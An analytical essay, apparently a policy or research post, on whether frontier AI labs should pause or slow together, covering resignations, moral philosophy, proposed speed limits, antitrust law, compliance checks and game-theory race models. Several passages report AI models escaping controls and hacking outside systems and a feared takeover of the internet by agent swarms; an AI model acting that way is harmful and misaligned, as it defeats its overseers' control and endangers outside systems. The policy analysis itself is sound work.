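No frontier lab has tried Irving's plan, and he told Reed that the labs' chief executives "only want to do the non-unilateral things". Anthropic has since done something a little like it. It delayed pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (Krym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights.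 Anthropic did not need anyone else to agree on what counted as a delay, which fits Irving's view of how a pause can begin. But it based the length of the delay on its own safety work and did not make restarting depend on whether rivals followed.

The main objection to unilateral pauses also comes from Anthropic, which warned in June that they could make the world less safe if less cautious developers kept advancing, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026). Decker's objection is much the same. It is a strong objection to stopping permanently, but a much weaker one to pausing for two months. Amodei calls six weeks a very substantial delay, because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A lab three months ahead could therefore pause briefly without losing its lead, though probably only once.

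The remaining disagreement is about timing. Plan C saves the whole lead for the end, while Irving's plan uses some of it now to learn whether rivals will follow. A lab that waits until the last months to find out will have no time left to act on the answer. The warning that a pause could backfire therefore does not defeat the case for a short pause by a lab with some lead to spare, though a lab that is level with careless rivals has less room to try one.

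### Leaving in public

People easily discount warnings from a company that is still building the thing it warns about. Amodei wrote in September that Anthropic's warnings and support for regulation had brought accusations of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture (seeking rules in its own favour). Someone who gives up a well-paid job over the danger is harder to accuse of this, and a lab that gave up revenue by stopping would be harder still. Its rivals would also learn that at least one competitor was willing to stop.

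Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned that same month, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (September 2026) described a surge in public attention to the danger. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports (October 2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when it needed to. On 8 October, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, made the general case for quitting in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*.

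Alexander objects that such departures weaken the fallback. If governments never agree on a global pause, the outcome will depend on how careful the leading labs are, and the people who have left will no longer be there to make them careful. Mowshowitz agrees that a global pause probably will not happen, that many of the good outcomes would come through Plan C, and that extreme forms of SURA could damage that plan. But he expects reasonable forms to help it on balance, and he thinks people who quit while raising the alarm obviously have an effect.

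The autumn's events partly support him. Attention rose after Coxon resigned, but the resignation was not the only possible cause, because several labs had also reported that their models had escaped controls and attacked outside systems. Greater attention also falls short of a law or a change of plan at a rival lab. And people do not always react to a visible stop. *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* reports that Altman called the Hugging Face breach, after which OpenAI paused training, the first security incident he had felt "very viscerally", and that he was surprised more people did not feel the same. But an accident forced that pause, and a lab that stopped in order to warn the world might get more attention.

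In discussing the loss of careful staff with Reed, Irving distinguished between one person leaving and everyone leaving. The labs already have many safety researchers, so one more adds less there than at a government or a nonprofit, and colleagues would take over part of a departing researcher's work. At the UK institute, he also found that some governments listened more readily to another government than to independent researchers. He therefore thinks many safety researchers should leave the labs, although it would probably be bad if all of them went to government at once.

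Bengio addressed everyone at these companies who puts safety first. If they all took his advice, it would be close to the mass departure that worries Irving. It would also be much bigger news than one resignation, and a lab might struggle to operate without them. Nobody has seen a departure on that scale, so it is hard to say which effect would be larger.

Employees can also argue for restraint without leaving, as the signatories of the July statement did. In March, Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic, argued in a personal capacity that people should try hard to make it possible to restrain AI development when safety requires it, and that even a temporary success could make a significant difference (Carlsmith, 2026, *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*). He added that the kinds of restraint actually on offer might still not be worth the trade-offs. Defenders of continuing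 can fairly cite such people against the claim that every worried employee must resign, but these defenders have not shown that any particular employee does more good by staying. Irving's point about diminishing returns suggests that many do not.

Some people also fear that raising the alarm could slow AI too much. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) argues that a pause would probably bring on an "AI winter", a long period of little funding and slow progress, because investment drives AI's progress in the short run and would be hard to restart once it lost momentum. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, finds this kind of worry baffling. She compares it to a person on fire refusing to be put out in case they can never get warm again. If AI is as valuable as its supporters think, she argues, people are unlikely to forget about it. She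 also considers the harm from too much regulation tiny compared with the harm from too little. Wolajacy's concern has some force against a long worldwide halt, but chips would keep improving during the halt, which would make a restart easier. The concern has little bearing on a few resignations or on one lab's pause.

### "If I don't do it, someone else will"

Some people would refuse to take part even if rivals never followed and nobody noticed their resignation. Mowshowitz holds that anyone building something that might kill everyone needs "a damn good reason" to continue. He does not consider himself a deontologist (someone who thinks certain acts are wrong whatever their results), but he thinks building such a thing looks wrong by a deontologist's standards.

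Jonathan Glover's "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (1975) examines people who admit that something is harmful but deny that their own part in it matters, sometimes on the grounds that their share is too small to count. Glover answered with a story about a hundred armed bandits who come upon a hundred villagers, each with a hundred beans for lunch. If each bandit takes one villager's whole lunch, each has plainly done harm. If each bandit instead takes one bean from every plate, no villager can notice what any one bandit did, yet the whole village still goes hungry. Glover concluded that a share of a harm counts even when it is too small to notice. So an engineer at a lab with thousands of employees cannot excuse the work by saying that one engineer hardly matters.

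The bean example does not settle whether a bandit should refuse if a hundred-and-first bandit is waiting to take whatever he leaves, because the villagers then lose just as much either way. For cases like this, Glover considered a principle from the novelist Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, who said that a person may be unable to keep a lie out of the world but can refuse to let it enter through them. Glover was wary of this principle because someone who refuses when refusing helps nobody may care more about keeping their own hands clean than about the victims. But he also thought that people who excuse themselves by saying someone else would do it anyway tend to overlook side effects, including how one person's refusal affects what others are willing to do.

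Bernard Williams had given the best-known case for refusing two years earlier, in *Utilitarianism: For and Against*, written with J. J. C. Smart. In his example, George is a chemist with a new doctorate, poor health, small children and no job. An older colleague can get him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons. The colleague points out that the research will go ahead anyway, and that if George refuses, the post will go to a man with no scruples, who will probably pursue the work with more zeal.

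A utilitarian, who judges acts by how much good or harm results, should tell George to accept, because his family will be better off and the weapons will be developed more slowly. Williams objected that each of us is specially responsible for what we ourselves do, as opposed to what other people do because we held back. If George must drop his deepest commitments whenever someone else's plans make that the most useful choice, his life is hardly his own. Williams described this as a loss of integrity.

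Consequentialists reply that George's integrity does not help the people whom the other chemist's weapons kill. This reply gets stronger as the stakes rise, and Williams partly accepted this. In his companion case, a traveller called Jim can save nineteen villagers from a firing squad by shooting a twentieth himself, and Williams thought that Jim probably should. If a careful lab really did make human extinction less likely by continuing, its founders' integrity would probably not be a sufficient reason for them to stop.

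But the lab's position is worse than George's in one important way, because he would fill an existing post and work slowly, while a frontier lab adds a competitor and tries to work at least as fast as the others. A closer parallel would be a chemist who opened a second weapons laboratory and hurried to keep it ahead of the first. That chemist could not defend the work only by saying that someone else would do it anyway, because the second laboratory might speed up the first.

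The excuse is also odd when several labs use it at once, since each cites the others. Derek Parfit described a similar case in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), in which two people shoot the same victim at the same moment and either shot alone would have been fatal. Each can truthfully say that the victim would have died anyway. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together cause harm, even if it makes no difference by itself.

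This is a good answer to a lab that says only that the harm would happen anyway. Most defenders of continuing claim more. Amodei thinks that Anthropic makes the outcome better by building AI, and Parfit's principle does not clearly imply that doing so is wrong. The moral argument does not refute the comparison premise, so someone who believes that premise on good evidence still has a reason to continue.

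### Every side can think it is the good one

In late November Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave another argument against the comparison premise. He starts from a version of the golden rule, that people should act in ways that would make the world better if everyone acted that way. He thinks Plan C fails this test. Its supporters reason that powerful AI is dangerous and that they are the good side, so they must build it first. Buterin compares this reasoning with an openly nationalist call for America to win the race, and finds the tone very different but the plan basically the same.

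Part of his complaint is that Alexander used to argue the opposite. Alexander once called reasoned debate an "asymmetric weapon" because it works better for whoever is right, whereas violence works equally well for anyone. Racing is like violence in this respect, since a careless lab that thinks it is careful can follow Plan C as easily as a careful one. Buterin adds that conflicts often have sincere people on both sides with good reason to think they are right, and that such conflicts can ruin everyone if neither side gives way.

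Alexander's first choice is still a mutual pause, but in a reply that Pace quotes, he argues that someone who tries for a bargain and fails need not then surrender. He says he would not ask Ukraine to give up a war it is stuck in, or ask a country to scrap its nuclear weapons while its enemies keep theirs. He also says he votes for the American party he considers the lesser evil and would not want its candidates to drop out.

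Pace thinks these are the wrong comparisons. He imagines that drug cartels in Mexico are preparing to overthrow the government. A group of citizens starts building its own militia to overthrow the government first, arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. If the government stops the cartels, he asks, should it reward the citizens' militia or arrest its members as well? He also describes a company that worked on AI safety until it began building its own doomsday device, on the grounds that its people are more upstanding and slightly smarter about safety than the competitor's.

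Alexander's comparison with Ukraine is reasonable if the main danger is that a bad government or company will use AI to dominate everyone else, since a decent side that gives up lets a worse one win. But if the main danger is that nobody can yet control the AI, the careful lab is building the same hazard as its rivals, as in Pace's examples, and its good intentions matter only so far as they make the AI safer. Plan C responds to the second danger at least as much as the first, so Alexander's analogies leave out much of what his critics object to.

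Buterin's objection shows that a lab's confidence in its own carefulness is poor evidence, because a careless lab could feel just as confident. One lab may still be the safest, just as one side in a war may be in the right. Alexander's reply does not make that confidence better evidence, since both armies in a war can also tell themselves that they must not surrender. A lab that bases its case on being the careful one would need to let outsiders compare it with its rivals. The access for outside evaluators that Amodei proposed in September would make this comparison possible if the rivals granted it too.

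## The case for slowing together

Someone who doubts that rivals would follow one lab's example can still want all of them to slow down. American frontier labs are so closely matched that a lab that waits 60 days alone may lose its place. If every lab waits 60 days, their order stays the same and each gets 60 more days for safety work. The labs do not have to trust one another, as long as somebody can make them all comply.

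Amodei became the best-known advocate of such a rule in September 2026, eight months after arguing that others would replace any company that stopped. AI's growing part in building its own successors and the Hugging Face breach had changed his mind about the pace. He worried that within six to twelve months a similar swarm of agents, more capable but no better aligned, could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers).

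### Amodei's three steps

The September plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Embedded evaluators. Every frontier company gives a team of outsiders ongoing access like an employee's. They check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help to assess how it trains its models as well as the finished product.
2. Coordination among democracies. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
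3. Global coordination. The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed on its own to embedded evaluators and called on governments to require them at other companies. Amodei compares these evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. A company that admits them gives up some privacy but loses little time, so this is the easiest of the three steps to take alone. It also prepares for the other two, because a lab that agrees to slow down will want to know whether its rivals are really slowing down too.

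Coordination among democracies is the point at which companies would give up speed. Amodei argues that if they slow down together, they can gain time for safety without losing commercial advantage or the American lead. Companies under the same rule could plausibly avoid losing commercial advantage to each other, but whether the American lead survives depends on how Chinese developers respond and how long the slowdown lasts.

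### A law and some experiments

On 30 November Amodei followed the plan with a five-principle outline for an American law. According to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter post about the essay, the law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

| Principle | What the law would require |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Assess the risks each time a frontier model starts training or internal use, and disclose serious incidents |
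| Testing and auditing | Submit to tests by government agencies or licensed outsiders, who could block releases and internal training |
| Embedded evaluators | Give outside evaluators access like an employee's |
| Speed limit | Wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one |
| Pacing the frontier | Hold back models that reach certain capability thresholds until safety and security have improved to match |

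The newest idea, a speed limit, targets recursive self-improvement, in which each AI model helps to build a better one and the process gets faster each time. Anthropic has started with a shorter version, under which it will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research to make future models more capable. Safety and security teams can use the model immediately. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) took the gap between 14 days and the full version's 60 to 90 days as a sign of the pressure that labs are under from investors and rivals. The gap also fits the case for a common rule, since a company can accept a longer wait when its rivals must wait too.

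Anthropic has also made greater sacrifices: it has delayed its next training run, paused general releases, and reassigned dozens of technical employees from building capabilities to safety and security work. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that more than 100 others, including several senior leaders of capabilities work, are now making the same move. The company also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei calls the voluntary steps experiments rather than permanent commitments, so Anthropic could drop them if no law follows.

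How much time would the speed limit gain? Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, put the proposal into a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37. The effect is small because researchers carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Suppose a new model lets them work 1.5 times as fast as the old one. In 60 days with the old model they do work that would have taken 40 days with the new one, so the wait costs them only 20 days. (These last figures are invented.)

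In September, Amodei hoped for an extra year or two. The modelled delay is about four months, and it depends on assumptions about how much AI speeds up research. The speed limit might still slow the most sudden jumps, but most of the extra time would have to come from the capability thresholds. Amodei's outline does not yet set their levels.

Even a year or two of slowdown may not be enough. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so it would probably require an international agreement. Amodei appears to think careful work during a domestic slowdown could be enough. They disagree mainly about how hard alignment is, and appealing to the race can't resolve that.

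### Who has agreed to what

Parekh writes that Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, backed the September plan within hours, while Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia dissented. But the supporters were agreeing with an essay, which did not commit them to a limit or a date.

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if every other company and country also paused, and he said he thought so. That condition is very demanding, since a single company or country could prevent the pause. In September, Altman said that OpenAI would delay its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Delaying the listing may ease pressure from shareholders, but it does not slow training. A general endorsement of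 a pause can also mean little. In March 2023, Musk signed the Future of Life Institute's letter calling for one, and that July he announced his own AI company, xAI.

The lab employees who signed the July letter addressed governments rather than their own employers. They asked the United States to support international work on the technical and political means to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Even someone who opposes a slowdown today can sign such a request. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) quotes the request and takes "pacing" to mean controlling when AIs above a given capability level are developed in a country or worldwide. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) complains that nobody knows what the word means in practice, so opponents attack plans that supporters do not have, and supporters promise benefits that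 may never arrive.

On 29 September President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being Trump's new official term for AI. The six were Amodei, Musk, Huang, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, described it, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control:

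- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep it from hacking other systems
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks the controls too
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company fixes what they find

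The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though it leaves open the possibility of later laws. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the firms should police themselves. Mascellino's account includes no penalty for breaking the agreement and no limit on how fast companies may develop models. A company could therefore pass every audit while training new models as quickly as before.

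Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", and later wrote that it advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators. Calling it a start is fair, because an outside auditor makes later promises easier to check. Self-policing already looked weak on the day of the signing, when *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

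### Antitrust law

Rival labs that agree to slow down may break the law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and labs that jointly delayed their next models would limit what customers can buy. A concern for safety is a weak defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional body had forbidden its members to bid against one another on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the argument, saying that exceptions for potentially dangerous goods and services would amount to repealing the statute.

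Amodei mentions the problem only briefly, saying that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. The antitrust risk depends on what the companies do together. Since 1961 the Supreme Court has generally protected rivals who jointly lobby for a law, even one that would hurt other competitors. Shared safety standards, like those the accord's signatories agreed to discuss, are also usually defensible. A private agreement not to start new training until spring would be much riskier.

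The Defense Production Act offers one way around this. Companies that follow a voluntary agreement approved by the government under the act have a defence against antitrust claims, although Congress wrote the act to strengthen national defence and a slowdown would be an unusual use of it. A statute that slows every lab would be simpler, because each company would be obeying the law rather than making an agreement with its rivals. Antitrust law gives labs a good reason not to arrange a slowdown in private, but it is a poor excuse for not asking Congress to require one, and it does not prevent a company from slowing down by itself.

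### Checking that everyone is waiting

A lab has a strong incentive to cheat on a waiting period, since a few weeks of secret work with the best model could put it ahead. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a way to check compliance. Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, as they train it. Before using a checkpoint for anything except safety testing, a developer would have to send an auditor the checkpoint's hash, a short fingerprint computed from the model's exact weights, and then wait. The wait would start at ten days and might rise to 90.

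The auditor can keep the hash without holding the weights, so the check creates no new copy to steal. If the developer later changes the model, its hash will no longer match. In an emergency, the auditor could release one checkpoint early for a specific purpose, such as countering a model that was already causing harm.

Developers could keep training during the wait. annawang considered blocking that too, but thought it would encourage them to submit fewer checkpoints for testing. It would also let algorithmic improvements accumulate, allowing a sudden jump once training resumed.

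A fingerprint cannot reveal a model that a lab never reported. Finding one requires somebody to see what runs on the lab's computers, which is a good reason to combine the scheme with embedded evaluators. The parties also need to agree on how much of an advance a model must be to count. Under annawang's proposal, the developer judges this first and is penalised if it turns out to be wrong. If the penalty is small, a lab might prefer to guess in its own favour.

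Lifland and colleagues suggested allowing only AIs trained at least nine months earlier to help with AI research. An evaluator could enforce this by looking at dates, without measuring capabilities. But such a simple rule would also hold back new models that were no more dangerous than old ones.

### Governments that want speed

Only governments can bind every lab, and the American government has mostly wanted them to go faster. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 said that "America is in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence" (quoted in the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year*, 2026). Newsday (2026) reported that Trump postponed signing an order on advanced AI in May 2026 because he feared it could weaken the country's technological lead. The version he signed in June was voluntary. It encouraged developers to give the government access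 to models 30 days before release, down from 90 in earlier drafts, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

When the accord came out in September, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Parekh says Washington had called Amodei's plan a hoax earlier that month.

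The labs are partly responsible for this attitude. Amodei says that authoritarian states must not build AI first, and officials who oppose a slowdown give much the same reason. He recommends both export controls on chips and more care at home, but a government that adopts only the export controls will leave its own companies to race.

Congress may be more receptive. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House, 2026), a discussion draft from June, has sections on transparency, independent audits and whistleblower protection, which overlap with much of what Amodei wants. After November's elections, Lotz (2026) noted in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the balance of power in Washington was about to shift and that calls for new restrictions were growing. Audits already have support from companies and lawmakers. A speed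 limit will be harder to pass, because opponents can say exactly how many days it would give China.

### Who gains from a slowdown

A slowdown may also benefit the companies that ask for it. In October 2025 David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to win regulation that favours it at the expense of start-ups. A company near the top can sell its current models for longer, and spend less on replacing them, if nobody is allowed to overtake it. It can also spread the cost of audits over billions of dollars in revenue, which a new competitor cannot do.

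Investors seemed pleased with the November announcement, which came eleven days after Anthropic went public. Its shares rose about 8% in early trading, to $98.85, having fallen below their offer price of $83 the week before. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported both the rise and growing criticism of the company from AI safety advocates. A single morning's trading is weak evidence, though, because investors may have expected less competition, lower spending or fewer accidents, or thought the shares had become cheap.

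A company that wanted a law to protect itself would probably ask Congress to override stricter state laws and shield it from lawsuits. Amodei instead wants states to remain free to go further in most areas, and he says that obeying AI legislation should not protect companies from liability, in a passage quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). His outline would also let outsiders block Anthropic's models. A capability threshold would stop the leaders first, giving companies behind them time to catch up.

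The charge still has some merit for a company that is just reaching the frontier. It would face mandatory tests and waiting periods for the first time, while its competitors already had staff to handle them and had helped write the rules. But opponents of a slowdown have financial interests too. Nvidia, whose chief executive rejected the September plan, sells the chips that labs use to train their models. Lawmakers have to judge a rule by its effects, because nearly everyone who knows enough to advise them stands to gain or lose money.

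### When a lab would stop

A lab that believes in slowing together could help by saying exactly what it would do if the others agreed. For example, it could promise not to start a training run larger than its last one as long as three named rivals did the same and embedded evaluators confirmed it every month. Outsiders could check that promise, and each rival would know what it would gain by holding back.

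No frontier lab appears to have published one like it. Amodei promised to stop if safe AI proved impossible, but he named no evidence that outsiders could check, and Anthropic itself judges whether rivals have met the conditions in Appendix A. OpenAI's 2018 charter was more specific in one way. In it, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building artificial general intelligence first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. But the promise applied only if another project was ahead, and OpenAI would decide which project qualified.

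Anthropic's waiting period comes closest. The company waits 14 days on its own but is asking for a law that requires 60 to 90, which shows roughly how much more delay it would accept if everyone had to wait. It is still unclear what Anthropic would do if OpenAI and Google adopted a 60-day wait voluntarily.

Concern about antitrust law may be part of the reason for such vagueness. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission brought an antitrust case against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons. Its chief executive had used a call with investors to signal that the company would stop cutting prices if its only rival cooperated. The commission treated this as an invitation to collude, even though no agreement followed. A public offer to stop training if named rivals stop might look similar. Labs could reduce that risk by asking Congress to require them and their rivals to stop, but the rivals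 could keep training until the rule became law.

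## What game theory says about one firm's restraint

A lab that stops without a promise from its rivals is betting on how they will respond. The easiest guess is that, since they are racing now, racing must be in their interest and they will continue whatever the lab does.

As Katja Grace argued in *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), the fact that others are racing does not show that the race is worth winning. Chess champions might play as hard as they can at an event that gives prizes only for checkers, and their chess would win them nothing. Grace also pictures rival cities, each hauling a wooden horse through its own gates before its enemies can do the same. Nobody knows whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers, so seeing other cities haul in theirs is a poor reason to want the biggest one.

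People use the race to justify speed that puts others at risk, and also to justify not trying to persuade rivals to slow down, since their incentives supposedly leave them no choice. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, points out that both uses require racing to be in the rivals' interest. If rivals are racing by mistake, better information could stop them without a treaty. Grace gives the example of eating sand, which people hardly ever do because they know it would do them no good.

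In an article for TIME in 2023, she listed what decides whether rushing pays:

- how much safety a slower pace buys
- how far one party's safety work protects everyone
- whether coming second is a small loss or a disaster
- how much the danger grows when others speed up
- how others respond

Grace is right about the logic, but firms can also race while understanding the risks. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Above a critical number of firms, they all race even though reaching artificial general intelligence has a negative expected value for them. Racing would not be a mistake for a firm in that position, because dropping out would not protect it from a catastrophe that another firm caused.

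Much therefore depends on whether a lab would still want to race if its rival had stopped. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a forum post from August 2026, models this choice for two sides. If neither builds the AI, neither gains or loses anything. If one builds it, there is a chance d of a catastrophe in which each side loses D. Otherwise the builder gains W and the other side loses W. The expected payoff from racing against a rival that has stopped is (1 − d)W − dD, which is negative when d is above W / (W + D). The two sides are in a prisoner's dilemma when d is below that threshold and in an assurance game when it is above.

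The switch comes at a risk of 10% if a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and at 1% if it is 99 times as bad. The post was a reply to Hunter Ash, who had written that deterrence could not work unless the risk was "well north of 50%". That threshold would be right only for someone who thought a catastrophe was no worse than winning was good.

The point at which the game becomes an assurance game does not depend on how bad losing would be, but fear of losing raises the trust each side needs before it holds back. Suppose there is a 20% risk of a catastrophe nine times as bad as winning is good. If losing is as bad as winning is good, a side should hold back when it thinks its rival is more than 44% likely to do the same. If losing is four times as bad, the threshold rises to 67%. A side that dreads a rival's victory can therefore have a reason to race even in an assurance game.

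### How likely rivals must be to follow

For a lab that wants only to avoid a catastrophe, one formula gives the trust it needs. Five numbers go into it:

- s is the chance that the lab builds the most powerful AI first if it continues
- p is the risk of catastrophe if the lab gets there first
- q is the risk if a rival gets there first
- r is the chance that rivals follow if the lab pauses
- c is the risk if they all pause

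Continuing carries a risk of sp + (1 − s)q, and pausing carries a risk of rc + (1 − r)q. Pausing is therefore safer when

r > (q − [sp + (1 − s)q]) / (q − c)

The numerator is the extra danger from a pause that no rival follows, and the denominator is how much safer a pause becomes if rivals follow.

For example, suppose s = 0.4, p = 0.10, q = 0.20 and c = 0.05. The risk is 16% if the lab continues, 20% if it pauses alone and 5% if everyone pauses. Pausing is safer than continuing if the chance that rivals follow is above 0.04 / 0.15, or about 27%.

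The lab's departure may also ease the pressure on its rivals, so that they take more care even if they keep developing AI. If their risk falls from 20% to 18% and the other numbers stay fixed, as they do for each change in the table, the threshold drops to 0.02 / 0.13, or about 15%.

| What changes | Chance of following needed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 27% |
| The lab is as dangerous as its rivals (p = 0.20) | 0% |
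| The lab is much safer than its rivals (p = 0.05) | 40% |
| The lab is nearly certain to be first (s = 0.9) | 60% |
| A shared pause achieves little (c = 0.15) | 80% |
| Rivals' risk falls to 18% once the lab stops | 15% |
| Rivals' risk falls to 16% once the lab stops | 0% |
| Rivals' risk rises to 22% once the lab stops | 35% |

The gap between p and q represents the comparison premise. If the gap is zero, the lab has nothing to lose by pausing. The rise to 22% represents Amodei's fear that rivals would become less careful without a safety-minded competitor. If the pause changes rivals' risk by only two percentage points, the threshold can be 15% or 35%, depending on the direction of the change.

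A leading lab needs more confidence than a trailing one to justify stopping, because its position is worth more. For a small company with almost no chance of arriving first, the threshold is close to zero. But rivals are also more likely to notice when a leader stops and have more reason to relax, so a high s may come with a high r.

The formula leaves out the benefits of AI and the chance that a rival would use a safe system to dominate everyone else. It also treats following as all or nothing, although rivals might slow down a little. It is mainly useful for showing where people disagree. Two people can agree that the lab is twice as safe as its rivals but disagree about pausing only because one puts r at 10% and the other at 40%. Estimating r requires a model of the rivals too.

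### Racing by cutting precautions

Armstrong and colleagues built the model that most later work starts from. Each team's score is its skill minus its precautions, and the team with the highest score wins. Precautions run from 0 to 1, and the winner's level of precautions is also the chance that its AI is safe. If no team knows any team's skill, including its own, each takes precautions of μ / (en), up to a maximum of 1. Here n is the number of teams, e is their enmity on a scale from 0 to 1, and μ is how widely skill can vary.

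With μ = 1 and full enmity, two teams each take half the possible precautions, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, it is 80%. If enmity falls by half, two teams take every precaution and the chance of disaster falls to zero, but with five teams it is still 60%.

These results explain why a race can be dangerous even if nobody wants a disaster. We can learn little about restraint from them, because the teams choose their precautions once, at the same moment, and cannot drop out, so no team can see another slow down and do the same.

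*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) simulates a population of players who respond to one another. They meet in pairs, race over many rounds and tend to copy whoever does well. Some always follow safety rules, some never do, and others start safely and then copy what their opponent did in the previous round. Unsafe players work faster but risk a setback that wipes out their winnings.

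Suppose unsafe players work 1.5 times as fast and the race is short, with a large prize at the end. What happens then depends on the chance of a setback:

- Below 33%, players are better off if everyone ignores the rules, and everyone does.
- Between 33% and 78%, players would be better off if everyone followed the rules, but unsafe behaviour spreads anyway.
- Above 78%, safe behaviour is best for the group and also takes over.

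If unsafe players work v times as fast, the boundaries are 1 − 1/v and 1 − 1/(3v). The second is higher because players are tempted to exploit a careful opponent. An unsafe player wins the whole prize against a safe one but splits it with another unsafe player.

Players who copy their opponents do not move these boundaries in a short race. They follow the rules in the first round, which lets an unsafe opponent get ahead, and then only match its speed, so the opponent still reaches the prize first. In a long race, where steady income matters more than the final prize, players who are safe or conditionally safe usually take over. Adding players to a short race widens the middle range until there is no range in which safety takes over, because a larger group is more likely to contain at least one player who ignores the rules.

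If powerful AI really is a year or two away, the short race is the relevant one, and the threat of copying a careless rival does little to restrain it. But the players only imitate success and never reason about the future, so the model may understate what a few well-informed companies could manage. (Researchers have built games on similar lines, including a two-company race that *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes.)

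### Firms that watch each other

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) modeled two firms that do reason ahead. Each can choose any speed from a full stop to full speed, and can change it at any moment. Safety, which stands for alignment research and society's preparedness, advances steadily but more slowly than a firm at full speed. There is no danger while the more advanced firm is at or behind the safety level. Once it passes that level, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits, and the risk never falls as the gap between the leading firm and safety widens.

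Each firm's profits grow with its own capability and shrink with its rival's. Fudenberg and Koh looked for equilibria, meaning pairs of strategies where neither firm would want to change its own strategy alone. They found three cases, depending on the effective hazard, a single number for how dangerous it would be to race ahead from the safety level.

| Effective hazard | In one example | What the firms do |
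|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Race |
| Between the two cutoffs | 0.5 to 1 | Both race or both pace, depending on what each expects |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1 | Pace, because always racing is no longer an equilibrium |

In the formulas, g is the speed of safety as a fraction of full speed, α is how strongly a firm's own progress raises its profits, and β is how strongly its rival's progress lowers them. The example uses g = ½, α = 2 and β = 1.

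The two cutoffs differ because slowing alone costs a firm more than slowing together. If both firms slow from full speed to the pace of safety, each loses (1 − g)α in profit growth but gets (1 − g)β back because its rival also slows. A firm that slows while its rival races gets nothing back, so the danger must be greater for slowing alone to be worthwhile.

The middle case is the assurance game again. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, the effective hazard is 0.9, and one firm is slightly ahead and has just reached the safety level. If it slows down and its rival does the same after catching up, neither firm ever faces the danger. If the rival never slows, the leader earns 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profits by slowing until the rival catches up, compared with 0.3448 by racing at once. Slowing against such a rival therefore reduces the leader's earnings by only about 1.5%. The loss would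 be larger in a market where being ahead mattered more.

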